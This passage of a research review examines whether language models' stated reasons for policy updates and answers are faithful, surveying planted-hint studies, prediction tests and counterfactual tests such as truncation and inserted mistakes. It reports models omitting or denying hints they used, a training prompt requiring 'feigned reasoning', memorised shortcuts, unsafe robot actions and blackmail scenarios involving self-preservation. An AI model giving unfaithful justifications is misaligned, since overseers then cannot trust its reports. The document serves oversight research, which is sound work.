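Suppose an update changes 0.5 to 0.7. Anyone comparing the two versions can tell that the cart will now respond more strongly to how fast the pole is tipping. They don't need the optimiser model's account of the change, because this line controls the cart. But they can't tell from the code why the model chose 0.7 rather than 0.6. If the model adds a comment such as "react sooner to prevent falls", that comment is another justification and may be unfaithful, like any other.

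Code can also reveal causes that a justification might leave out. In Point Maze, where a controller has to push a ball through a maze to a goal, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found that PromptPO had reproduced the standard maze's layout from public documentation, even though it had no internet access. They switched to a new maze and used a language model to help audit the generated controllers for similar shortcuts.

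If the controller for the standard maze had come with the justification "Steers around the walls on the way to the goal," that description could have been correct, but it would have hidden that the optimiser model had remembered where the walls were. A map written into the code is visible, and a reader who knows that the prompt contained no map has a reason to ask where it came from.

Irshayyid and colleagues found that secretly rescaling the parameters improved the average score on all three versions of a four-legged walking task. They suggest that rescaling weakens the model's assumptions from training about which values are sensible. This is still a hypothesis, and the same rescaling lowered the score on a highway-driving task from 123 to 90. But if it is right, remembered values had been influencing the updates, and nobody could have discovered this by reading the parameters, which are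 only a list of numbers.

People who can read a program can't always predict what it will do. In the grid worlds, PromptPO's controllers ran a planning algorithm at every step, using estimates of how the environment behaves, so a reader could follow the algorithm and still not know which way the agent would turn. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), one of several recent attempts to evolve controllers as code, lists as a research question whether evolved programs are easier to interpret than neural networks. Some kinds of policy allow stronger checks than reading. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) cites an earlier method, VIPER, that produces decision trees suitable for formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that the policy has some stated property.

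Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, also make the update rule readable. They simulate commuters rather than control a machine. Each day, a language model receives a group of commuters' travel experience and flags the routes that worked well. A fixed formula then raises the probability that the group will use those routes, with a step size that shrinks over time.

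If the formula moves the probability of a flagged route a tenth of the way towards 1, a probability of 0.40 becomes 0.46, and anyone can explain exactly how. Only the flag still needs a justification, and people can compare the flag with the recorded travel times. In Sun and Li's basic tests, this arrangement stayed stable and came close to the equilibrium that traffic theory predicts, whereas strategies that the language model updated by itself kept fluctuating. The drawback is that the model can't propose changes that the formula doesn't allow.

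### Language models that drive the robot themselves

*Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses a general-purpose model directly as the robot's policy, with no separate controller. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in this role on 42 simulated manipulation tasks. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials, while the best of the 40 purpose-trained policies on the public leaderboard reached 19.3%. Zhang and colleagues halted their tests on real robots after unsafe actions damaged equipment.

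This setting has no policy update in the sense used so far, because the model chooses each motion as it goes and its weights stay fixed. But its words can still affect later motions. For each motion, the model gives the target positions and then a note with its reason. The note comes too late to affect that motion, but it stays in the input for the rest of the episode, whereas camera images drop out after two turns. The notes may therefore preserve information from images the model no longer has.

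In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues reversed the coordinate axes without explaining the change. During a successful episode, the model wrote that it had been confusing forward and back. This note may have guided its later motions, but the model also received new images and measurements of where the arm had ended up. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is impossible to tell from the record which inputs caused the correction.

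Astra again acted as an optimiser model in a piano-playing test. It wrote a controller that sends 45 joint commands to two robotic hands every 0.05 seconds, and it improved the code through simulated trials.

*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) combines the two approaches. A programming agent writes and revises tools as code, and a second model chooses which tool to run next each time one finishes. The system freezes the tools before evaluation, so engineers can inspect them in advance, but the second model still chooses their order while the robot is running.

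## How often do language models report the real reasons for their answers?

The makers of these systems did not test whether their optimiser models' justifications were faithful. Other researchers have run many such tests on language models that answer questions, where the experiment is simpler. They add a hint that pushes the model towards a particular answer. If the answer changes, they check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

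### A hint that changes the answer

Turpin and colleagues introduced this experiment in 2023. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biases to the prompt, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or a claim that an expert favoured one option. The models' answers shifted in line with the biases, but their step-by-step explanations never mentioned them.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to models that write reasoning traces. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in the trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking explanation is not evidence that the model reported its real reasons. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes related cases in which a model used a hint but denied seeing one.

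Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint attributed that option to a Stanford professor. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option, which happened 10,276 times. The models acknowledged the hint in their traces in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

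These figures are much higher than Anthropic's, but the two studies don't form a trend. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both, and its rate in Young's was 74.8%. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the standard for acknowledgement was looser. The standard has a large effect on the figures. For the main results, Young used a judge model to determine whether the reasoning depended on the hint. 
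A second method counted a matching keyword as sufficient, which raised the overall figure to 82.6% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 68.3% to 98.9%.

The rate at which influential hints were acknowledged in the traces also varied by the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% for statements that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation.

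### What reaches the reply

Most of these figures describe reasoning traces, whereas a justification in Prompted Policy Search is part of the reply. Using keywords alone, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% of traces and 0% of replies. Abu Hara and colleagues used the same model family to rerun Prompted Policy Search. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a further analysis of 10,506 influenced answers, found that 55.4% had an acknowledgement only in the trace and 11.8% had none in either the trace or the reply.

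Part of this gap may exist because Young's prompts asked the models to select an option, not to explain what had influenced them, so a reply that gave only the answer met the request. Prompted Policy Search, by contrast, explicitly asks for an explanation.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) also asked explicitly, telling the model to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information that the answer depended on, or "none". The 1,708 questions covered trivia and common misconceptions, and the supplied information was a user's tentative suggestion, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

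They also used a more careful test of influence than a single before-and-after comparison. After the model had answered with the suggestion present, they ran the question four more times without it. The suggestion counted as influential if the model had given the suggested answer and gave it at most once in the four reruns. If the answer came back at least three times, the model evidently didn't need the suggestion, and crediting it would be a mistake. These are the results for six of the eleven leading commercial models they tested:

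| Model | Answers the suggestion changed | Credited when it changed the answer | Credited when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 126 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 207 | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 270 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 282 | 71% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 225 | 8% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 184 | 1% | 0% |

When Claude Opus 5.5 took its answer from the suggestion, it almost always presented the answer as its own. GPT-5 mini credited the suggestion nearly as often when it had made no difference as when it had changed the answer, so its acknowledgements were little evidence of whether the suggestion had mattered. When a model's accuracy is averaged over these two kinds of case, random guessing scores 50%. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the eleven models, at 66%.

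A model can also credit one source much more often than another. When the researchers put an answer key in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, Gemini 3.1 Pro credited the key in 92% of the 40 cases where it influenced the answer. It credited user suggestions in only 8% of the cases where those influenced the answer.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

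Mayne and colleagues object that planted hints only work on models that are swayed by them, and that capable models are swayed less and less often. The table partly supports this, since suggestions changed Claude Opus 5.5's answer in only 126 of about 3,400 prompts. Mayne and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't depend on tricking the model.

In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then pick another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. A second model, the predictor, has to guess what the first model will say about the new patient. It guesses once knowing only the first model's original answer, and once with the explanation as well. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

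(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor gets 70 of 100 altered cases right without explanations and 79 with them, the explanations have raised its score by 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. On average across five predictors, every model's explanations helped, providing 11% to 37% of the possible improvement and raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The conclusion was the same when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations.

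The gain varied widely between subjects. It averaged 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas, and for some pairings of model and dataset it was negative or indistinguishable from zero. Some of the shortfall arises because models can answer the same question differently on different runs, which no explanation can predict. But for the two models Mayne and colleagues checked, a perfect predictor could have reached 78% and 91%, while the explanations achieved only about 35%.

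Any sensible explanation of an answer might help a predictor, regardless of who wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by between 1.7 and 4.3 points across five families. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Researchers studying introspection investigate the same possibility by other methods.

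The advantage is consistent but small. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model that had played no part in producing the answer. Perhaps capable models weigh the symptoms of heart disease in similar ways, so one model's explanation helps predict another's answers. If the same held for policy updates, a supervisor could get most of the predictive value by asking an unrelated model why the update might make sense, but would learn little about where the update's numbers came from.

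Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong when given the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

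That example looks like a hidden bias, but most of the failures probably occurred because models struggle to explain how they use the features most relevant to the task, as Mayne and colleagues conclude. When the task was to predict someone's income, misleading explanations were more common if the altered case changed the person's education or occupation, but not if it changed their race, sex or age. An optimiser model with hundreds of scores to draw on would also struggle to explain how it used them.

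### Why both findings can hold

A hypothetical model screens 1,000 patients. In 960 cases it relies on the symptoms and says so. In the other 40 it follows a remark the referring doctor left in the file but still cites the symptoms in its explanation. A planted-hint study would include only cases like those 40 and find that the model never discloses the real reason, while a prediction study would average over all 1,000 and find the explanations useful.

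The two methods also vary different parts of the input. The prediction study changes a patient's age or cholesterol but never adds or removes a doctor's remark, so an explanation that omits the remark scores no worse, even if the remark determined the model's answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short text has to leave out most of what a neural network computes. They sampled many explanations for each question from three small models. When the hint came from a professor, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 tries about 90% of the time, and the other two did so less than 50% of the time. When the hint was a line of metadata or a visual mark, extra tries made little difference.

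The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that mentions the hint in 13% of its explanations will mention it at least once in 16 tries about 89% of the time, if the tries are independent. A supervisor who reads one justification per update would see the hint mentioned only 13% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava's other evidence is stronger. They replaced explanations that omitted the hint with three dots before the model gave its answer. In many settings, the answer changed more than 20% of the time, so the explanations had contributed to the answer without mentioning the hint. This evidence doesn't extend to justifications like those Prompted Policy Search produces, which are written after the parameters and so can't contribute to them.

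An incomplete explanation can still mislead. A good summary can leave out minor factors, but in the planted-hint cases the missing factor decided the answer. Explanations may therefore be a fair guide to what a model usually responds to but a poor basis for approving a particular output. Mayne and colleagues themselves warn that an average of this kind may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

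### Reasons for numbers

No published study appears to have tested whether the reasons a language model gives for the parameters it proposes are what led it to propose them. A few experiments with numbers and scores have tested something similar.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report numerical weights that guide their choices. They invented 100 characters who each faced one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. GPT-4o, the main model in Prompted Policy Search, was shown 50 examples per character, which never stated the weights, and learned to choose as that character would.

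The researchers then used fresh choices to work out how heavily GPT-4o weighed each attribute, and asked it in separate conversations to report those weights. The correlation between the stated and actual weights was 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match. For GPT-4o without the extra training, it was only 0.10, so the trained model wasn't relying on common sense about condos. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74.

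This is real but partial self-knowledge about numbers, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation. But it concerns preferences that were trained into the model and applied to thousands of choices, whereas an optimiser model has to explain a single proposal based on scores it may be reading for the first time.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave a model something closer to a reward history. The model had 50 turns at pressing buttons that paid random amounts, some better on average than others, and the prompt listed its earlier presses and what each had paid. In one experiment, Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight Google model, had to apply a standard formula that adds a bonus for rarely tried buttons, write out the working, and then press the button with the highest total.

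The model identified the right button in its written reasoning 87% of the time. Even then, it usually pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues report that it did this 58% of the time in their results and 64% in their introduction, and that it pressed the button its reasoning favoured 21% of the time. If a program had stored the reasoning as the justification for each press, many of those justifications would have been correct and plausible but unfaithful.

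Gemma 2 is far weaker than current models, and Schmied and colleagues did not test larger ones, though they expect the same pattern. A more recent paper, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), describes an agent in a simulated maze-like world that correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction. In both cases, the text visibly contradicts the action. It would be just as easy to catch a justification with the words "raised the weight" beside a weight that fell, but harder to catch one that cites a real trend beside a number the trend didn't produce.

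*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) gave language models almost the same job as plain Prompted Policy Search. The models saw earlier proposals and their losses and proposed new points, without being told what function they were minimising. They often moved in a nearly straight line, which either led quickly to a good solution or committed them to a poor direction. A faithful justification for such a proposal might be only that it continued the previous step. A justification that cited trends in the scores could overstate how much the history influenced the proposal.

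### From answers to updates

Supervisors may therefore need to watch for justifications of policy updates that cite a factor that had no effect, as much as for those that omit one that did. A trend in the scores is the obvious reason to give, whether or not it affected the proposal. As with GPT-5 mini's acknowledgements, if the same reason appears every time, a supervisor can't tell when it is true.

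When an optimiser model explains a policy update, the influence it is most likely to omit is a solution it remembers from training. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A good set of remembered cart-pole weights would also be a helpful influence. The comparison is loose because the puzzle hints were in the prompt and remembered weights would not be. The optimiser model would therefore have even less to refer to in its explanation.

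A reward history also differs from a hint because it contains no sentence stating the conclusion. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar difference with 15 open-weight models. The prompts asked for a position on an issue such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and included evidence of the user's leanings, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails and browsing history.

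When the answer followed the user's leanings, every model's trace was less likely to record the decision to tailor it if the model had to infer those leanings from raw material than if it had a summary. Difficulty in reading the material doesn't fully explain this gap. The 11 models that Gema and colleagues checked identified the leanings more than 80% of the time, and the gap remained between summaries and raw material that the models had rated as similarly clear. Instructing the models to name their sources didn't generally remove it either. A list of scores is also raw material, but the same gap may not appear there. A model may have learned not to say that it is telling people what they want to hear, whereas admitting that it followed a trend in scores isn't awkward.

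The size of the history is a further problem. While a hint either changes a multiple-choice answer or doesn't, an update may depend slightly on each of 300 earlier scores, none of them decisive, and a two-sentence justification can't list them all.

One advantage of numerical outputs is that the size of an influence on them can be measured. For example, if the prompt includes an engineer's remark that the pole tips quickly, the weight on angular velocity might average 1.4 over many runs, compared with 1.1 without the remark. The remark then accounts for 0.3 of the weight, and a justification that never mentions it omits a measurable influence. Running both policies in a simulator would also show how the 0.3 difference affects the cart, whereas a changed answer to a trivia question has no such consequences to measure.

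Models may also be able to make claims about themselves that are more specific than a general reason. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines explanations in which a model edits an input so that its own answer should change, which researchers can check by running the edited version. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Some of this rise may come from larger models being better at the task, since an edit that turns a glowing review into a hostile one would flip almost any model's answer. By contrast, model size explained very little in Young's study, and Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among commercial models. For a policy update, the equivalent claim would be that the optimiser model would have reduced the weight instead of raising it if certain named scores had been lower.

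## How can a justification be tested from outside the model?

Anyone who has the reward history and can call the optimiser model can test a claim such as "I would have lowered this weight if those scores had been lower" by changing the scores and asking again, without access to the model's internals. In every outside test of faithfulness, the tester changes one thing, holds the rest fixed, and watches the update. Correctness is easier to test, because the tester only has to compare the justification with the scores or with new runs of the controller, so it makes sense to test correctness first.

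### Six scores and a claim

Zhou and colleagues print a short example of a reward history, with six sets of three parameters. Here they are in order of how far the last parameter, params[2], lies from zero:

| params[0] | params[1] | params[2] | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.2 | −0.5 | −571.42 |
| −6.3 | −4.5 | 1.2 | −941.31 |
| −2.1 | −1.6 | −2.6 | −116.18 |
| −1.6 | −10.7 | −3.4 | −447.54 |
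| 4.1 | −2.4 | −4.4 | −5,611.77 |
| −3.4 | 2.0 | 5.5 | −4,177.97 |

Suppose an optimiser model reads this history, proposes a policy with params[2] at 0.3, and gives this justification, invented for the example:

> Keeping params[2] near zero raises the score.

The scores contradict this. The value nearest zero, −0.5, scored −571.42, while −2.6 scored −116.18, the best of the six. The scores would support a weaker claim, since the two values furthest from zero scored by far the worst. An engineer who glanced only at those two rows might well find the justification plausible.

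Even the weaker claim describes only a correlation across six trials. All three parameters differ from row to row, so params[0] or params[1] could have caused the bad scores.

A longer history doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) analysed about 20,000 before-and-after comparisons from programs that rewrite prompts automatically. The programs often changed several features of a prompt at once and tended to add certain instructions after earlier prompts had failed. Gong and Wen adjusted for each prompt's state before the edit but still describe their findings as associations, not causes. An optimiser model's reward history has the same weakness, because the model picks each new policy in response to earlier scores.

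### Varying one parameter

A proper test holds params[0] and params[1] fixed, varies params[2], and runs each controller for the same number of episodes. For example, an engineer could start from the best row and try values of −2.6, −2, −1, 0 and 1 for params[2].

If these scores come from the version of Mountain Car that they appear to fit, a rough calculation can predict the result. The controller sets the force on the car as follows:

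force = params[0] × position + params[1] × velocity + params[2]

The velocity never exceeds 0.07, so the middle term is usually small. The penalty at each step is a tenth of the square of the force. The position at the bottom of the valley is about −0.5, so with params[0] at −2.1, the first term there is about 1.1. The requested force at that point is therefore smallest when params[2] is about −1.1.

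At that setting the car should score close to 0 because it applies almost no force, and it never reaches the flag. Setting params[2] to zero should score roughly −60, which is better than the −116 in the history but not the best available. With params[0] at 4.1, the best value of params[2] would be about 2.

The justification is therefore wrong as a general rule, although moving params[2] from −2.6 to zero would help in this case. The right value depends on params[0], so the engineer should repeat the test with different values of the other parameters. In tasks with more randomness, such as Frozen Lake, the engineer would also need to run many episodes for each setting.

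This only tests the claim about the controller, however carefully the engineer does it. The optimiser model might have chosen 0.3 because it misread the scores, because it tends to favour small numbers, or for some other reason, and the controller would behave the same way in each case.

### High marks for correct explanations

In *ECCO*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked explanations against evidence on a larger scale. Their system tunes a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. A compiler can apply more than a hundred optional transformations, called passes, and the compiled program's speed depends on which passes it applies and in what order. A small language model reads 56 statistics about a program, writes a rationale, and proposes a sequence of passes. The rationale includes predictions, for example that a pass will remove ten load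 instructions.

Pan and colleagues recorded what each pass did and gave the record and the rationale to five other language models to judge. On average, the judges marked 91.24% of the rationales correct, according to the paper's text (its table gives 91.05%). The strictest judge accepted 78.96% and the most lenient 99.84%. All five judges marked every rationale correct for two small sets of 11 and 12 programs.

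The judges were also told not to analyse numerical predictions, so they could accept a rationale with the wrong numbers. In the one rationale that Pan and colleagues print in full, two different passes have the same full name.

Pan and colleagues call this a measure of faithfulness, but under this report's definitions it measures correctness. A model could pick a sequence of passes because it resembles sequences from its training, and then accurately describe what those passes do.

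The training makes this a real possibility. A larger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, received the best known sequence of passes for each training program and the measured effects of every pass. It then had to write a rationale as if it had predicted those effects from the initial statistics alone, a rule labelled the "feigned reasoning principle" in its prompt. The small model learned from these rationales.

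The rationales may still help. When the small model trained without them, its first attempts reduced the estimated running time by 1.27%, compared with 4.38% for the standard version. But removing the rationales changes the whole course of training, so this comparison can't show whether a particular statement in a rationale affected the sequence that followed. In the complete system, a separate search algorithm then alters the sequence, so the rationale explains only the model's initial version.

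Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) studied explanations from five language models that directly controlled a heater and a fan, with no separate policy to update. Every simulated minute, the model received the temperatures inside and outside a box and the target temperature, then replied with a short explanation followed by the heater and fan settings. The researchers assessed whether the explanations described the heater and fan correctly, matched the chosen settings, went beyond the obvious, formed a coherent argument, and looked ahead.

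Checking a model's explanation against the fan's actual effect and the setting the model chose is easy and catches serious failures. The smallest model, Gemma-3 1B, sometimes explained that the fan would warm the box, or turned the fan on right after explaining that no action was necessary. The two largest models, Qwen-3 14B and GPT-4o, always gave explanations that matched their settings.

That match is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the prompt already stated that the heater raises the temperature, that the fan lowers it, and that small errors call for small settings. A model could repeat those rules in every explanation, whatever produced its settings. GPT-4o's explanations were forward-looking more often than Qwen's, but Qwen kept the box closer to the target and used the heater and fan less. Østensen and colleagues call the explanations plausible but warn that they may not be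 faithful.

### Reversing the trend in the scores

If a justification attributes an update to a trend in the scores, a tester can reverse the trend and ask the model for the update again. *Position* (2026), a paper about training language models to be self-consistent, describes the general method. The tester writes a new prompt that changes the factors that were decisive according to the model's reasoning, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies.

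In the example, the tester could swap the scores of the rows with −0.5 and −4.4, and those of the rows with 1.2 and 5.5. The two values nearest zero would then have the worst scores. The tester would collect perhaps 50 replies to each version of the history and compare both the parameters and the justifications:

| params[2] in the new replies | The new justifications | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
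| Moves away from zero | Cite the reversed trend | The trend influenced the update, and the justification reflects that |
| Moves away from zero | Still favour values near zero | The scores influenced the update, but the justification misreports how |
| Stays near zero | Cite the reversed trend | The justification follows the scores, but the parameters come from something else |
| Stays near zero | Still favour values near zero | Neither depends on the trend |

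The justification could agree with the parameters by coincidence under the original history. Altering the history breaks that coincidence, so it can expose a justification that had looked faithful.

With only six rows, the swap also changes how the scores relate to params[0] and params[1], so a shift in params[2] might be a response to those changes instead. A longer history would let the tester swap scores between rows that differ mainly in params[2].

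In *Prior or Feedback?*, Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026) ran a similar test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 20 trials to find good training settings for a neural network that predicts how physical quantities change over time. In each trial, it chose 12 settings and then received the network's error. The researchers went back to points in 18 recorded searches, shuffled the errors among the settings already tried, and asked the model for its next proposal again. They needed only the proposal, so they didn't have to retrain the network.

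Shuffling the errors moved the proposals 0.085 further from the original than a control edit did, on a scale where completely changing one of the 12 settings counts as 1/12, or about 0.083. The control edit rewrote the same errors in scientific notation, such as 1.29e-2 instead of 0.0129. It changed more characters than shuffling did, yet it moved the proposals no further than asking the same question again. Shuffling moved the proposals further than the control edit in all 18 searches, which is good evidence that the model used the error values.

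Shuffling affected some settings more than others. The number of steps ahead that the network trains on changed in 49.6% of proposals after shuffling, compared with 14.4% when the model received the same prompt again. For the choice of training algorithm, the figures were 7.8% and 6.3%. Chan and Mora Jimenez didn't test the settings individually for statistical significance, and they didn't examine the model's stated reasons. But if the pattern is real, a justification that attributes the choice of training algorithm to past scores deserves more suspicion than one that attributes the number of steps to them.

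Older models gave a different result in a search for genes. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) had language models pick genes to switch off, and gave them either the true results or randomly reassigned ones. On one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 relevant genes with true results and 57.6 with reassigned ones. The reply format required a written reflection before the choices, so the agent could have been discussing results that made no difference to its success.

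Gupta and colleagues based their conclusion that the models were insensitive to feedback on how well the searches did, not on which genes the models picked. The random results may have changed the models' choices without making them much better or worse, so a test of justifications should compare the proposals themselves.

### Editing the instructions

A justification may instead cite something in the fixed part of the prompt, such as the stated optimum or the step size in Prompted Policy Search. Suppose the justification is "Tried a distant region because the scores are well below the optimum." The tester could delete the stated optimum, sample again, and measure how far the new proposals are from the best policy so far. If they are as far away as before, the model didn't need the stated optimum to explore.

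Changing a figure in the prompt is more informative than deleting it. If the best cart-pole score so far is 210, the tester could replace the stated optimum of 500 with 210. A model that follows the prompt should then stop exploring and make small refinements. If the step size controls exploration, cutting it from 1.0 to 0.3 should shrink the typical change in each parameter to about a third.

Chan and Mora Jimenez also changed part of a prompt before the model had received any scores. The prompt described the equation that the network would have to learn, either the advection equation or Burgers' equation, or gave no description. The advection equation describes a pattern moving at a constant speed, while Burgers' equation describes one that also steepens and spreads out. The model set the learning rate to 0.001 in 80% of its proposals with the advection description, 39% with the Burgers'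 description, and 40% with no description.

A justification that cited the advection equation as the reason for choosing a rate of 0.001 could therefore be faithful, but one that cited Burgers' equation for a lower rate would be doubtful, because the model chose low rates about as often with no equation.

### Replacing the reasoning

When a model writes its reasoning before the parameters, the tester can also change the reasoning. Call the reward history H, the reasoning z and the new parameters θ. The test compares two probabilities:

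P(θ | H, z) with P(θ | H, do(z = z′))

The left-hand expression is the probability of each possible update when the model has read H and written z. The right-hand expression is the probability of each update when the tester has replaced z with a contrary text z′ and let the model continue. The word "do" comes from Judea Pearl's notation for causal questions and means that someone outside the model set the text to z′.

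For example, the conclusion in z might be that params[2] should stay near zero, and in z′ that it should be about −3. If the proposals move towards −3, the text influences the update. If they stay near zero, either the model wasn't relying on the text or it derived its original conclusion again from H.

The test is unnecessary for the justifications in Prompted Policy Search because the model writes them after the parameters. It is useful for systems such as *SAS-Prompt*, where the model writes the analysis first, and for models that write a reasoning trace.

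In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known tests of this kind, using multiple-choice questions. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning short after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

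In the inserted-mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence of the original model's reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The inserted error changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6% but chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%, so it had evidently used the altered text.

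Both tests would be easy to apply to policy updates. A tester could stop the analysis before it reaches params[2] and request the parameters immediately. A tester could also change "the best run had params[2] at −2.6" to "at 2.6" and check whether the proposed value changes sign.

Interpreting the results is harder. On the easiest science questions, the model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning, so the reasoning could have changed few of the answers. A justification may likewise have little effect on an update when the next step is obvious. Lanham and colleagues also caution that reasoning can influence an answer and still be unfaithful, for instance if it omits something else that affected the answer.

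*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) applies one of their measures to three other model families and calls passing such tests necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It also reports Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that the tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether they are faithful.

A justification may not need to influence the parameters to be faithful. Lanham and colleagues accept that an explanation can be faithful even when the model settled on its answer before writing it. A justification in Prompted Policy Search could be faithful in this way, even though it cannot pass a test that requires such influence.

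Results also vary between models. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) applies both tests to models that answer questions using documents, some of which contradict what the models learned in training. Planting a mistake in the reasoning cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 78.1% to 28.0% but had almost no effect on the accuracy of three Claude models. The method that produced the reasoning had improved the Claude models' accuracy too, so reasoning can accompany better answers without causing them.

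Cutting off the later steps lowered Gemini's accuracy to 32.6%, a slightly smaller drop than the inserted mistake caused, so some of that drop may have come from the disruptive wording of the inserted text. The inserted-mistake test is also an unreliable way to detect unfaithful reasoning, since its agreement with the labels in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) varied widely across four models.

### Text the model might really have written

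A language model computes each token from the text so far, whoever wrote it, so z′ has the same effect as if the model had written it. But the model might almost never produce z′, in which case its reaction may reveal little about how it uses its own reasoning.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that artificial edits to reasoning had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with *resampling*. In resampling, the tester lets the model write many alternative versions and selects those with the desired property. For a policy update, the tester could collect 200 analyses of the same history, separate those favouring a higher params[2] from those favouring a lower one, and compare the parameters that follow. This works only if the model reaches each conclusion in some of the analyses.

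Deleting a sentence to test its effect can also fail because the model makes the same point again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample until the point no longer reappears, count the attempts, and measure the effect of its absence. In scenarios where models could blackmail someone, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the decision, although a reader might take them for the motive.

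The same tests can be applied to text from earlier rounds, such as PromptPO's reflections. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, altered the stored experience of agents built on 13 language models. The agents consistently depended on raw records of their experience, but they often ignored or misinterpreted condensed versions, even when those were the only experience available. An optimiser model might likewise respond to the scores while making little use of the lessons it wrote about them.

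*FGSS-BO* (2026) tests these two influences separately. Its system uses a language model to search for good settings, guided by a set of hypotheses that it maintains. In one version, the system built and updated its hypotheses from shuffled results, while the part that predicts scores still used the true ones. The final score was slightly better with true results, and early progress was faster with shuffled ones, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore didn't establish that accurate hypotheses helped.

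### Asking for reasons first

For Prompted Policy Search, a simple experiment would be to ask for the explanation on line 1 and the parameters on line 2, using the same histories as before. If the parameters are much the same in either order, writing the explanation first probably has little effect on them. If they differ, the explanation may have influenced them, but so may the extra text or the unfamiliar format.

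A third version could put meaningless filler of the same length before the parameters. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy didn't improve, so extra text alone didn't explain why reasoning had helped their model. If an optimiser model's parameters changed after a real explanation but not after filler, the explanation's content would be the likelier cause. Replacing the explanation with a contrary one would test this directly.

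Putting the explanation before the parameters also creates a slightly different system. Even if explanations influence the parameters in that order, justifications written in the original order may still be unfaithful. An engineer who wants explanations that influence the parameters has to keep the new order, even if it makes the search worse.

### Sampling, strange histories and other paths

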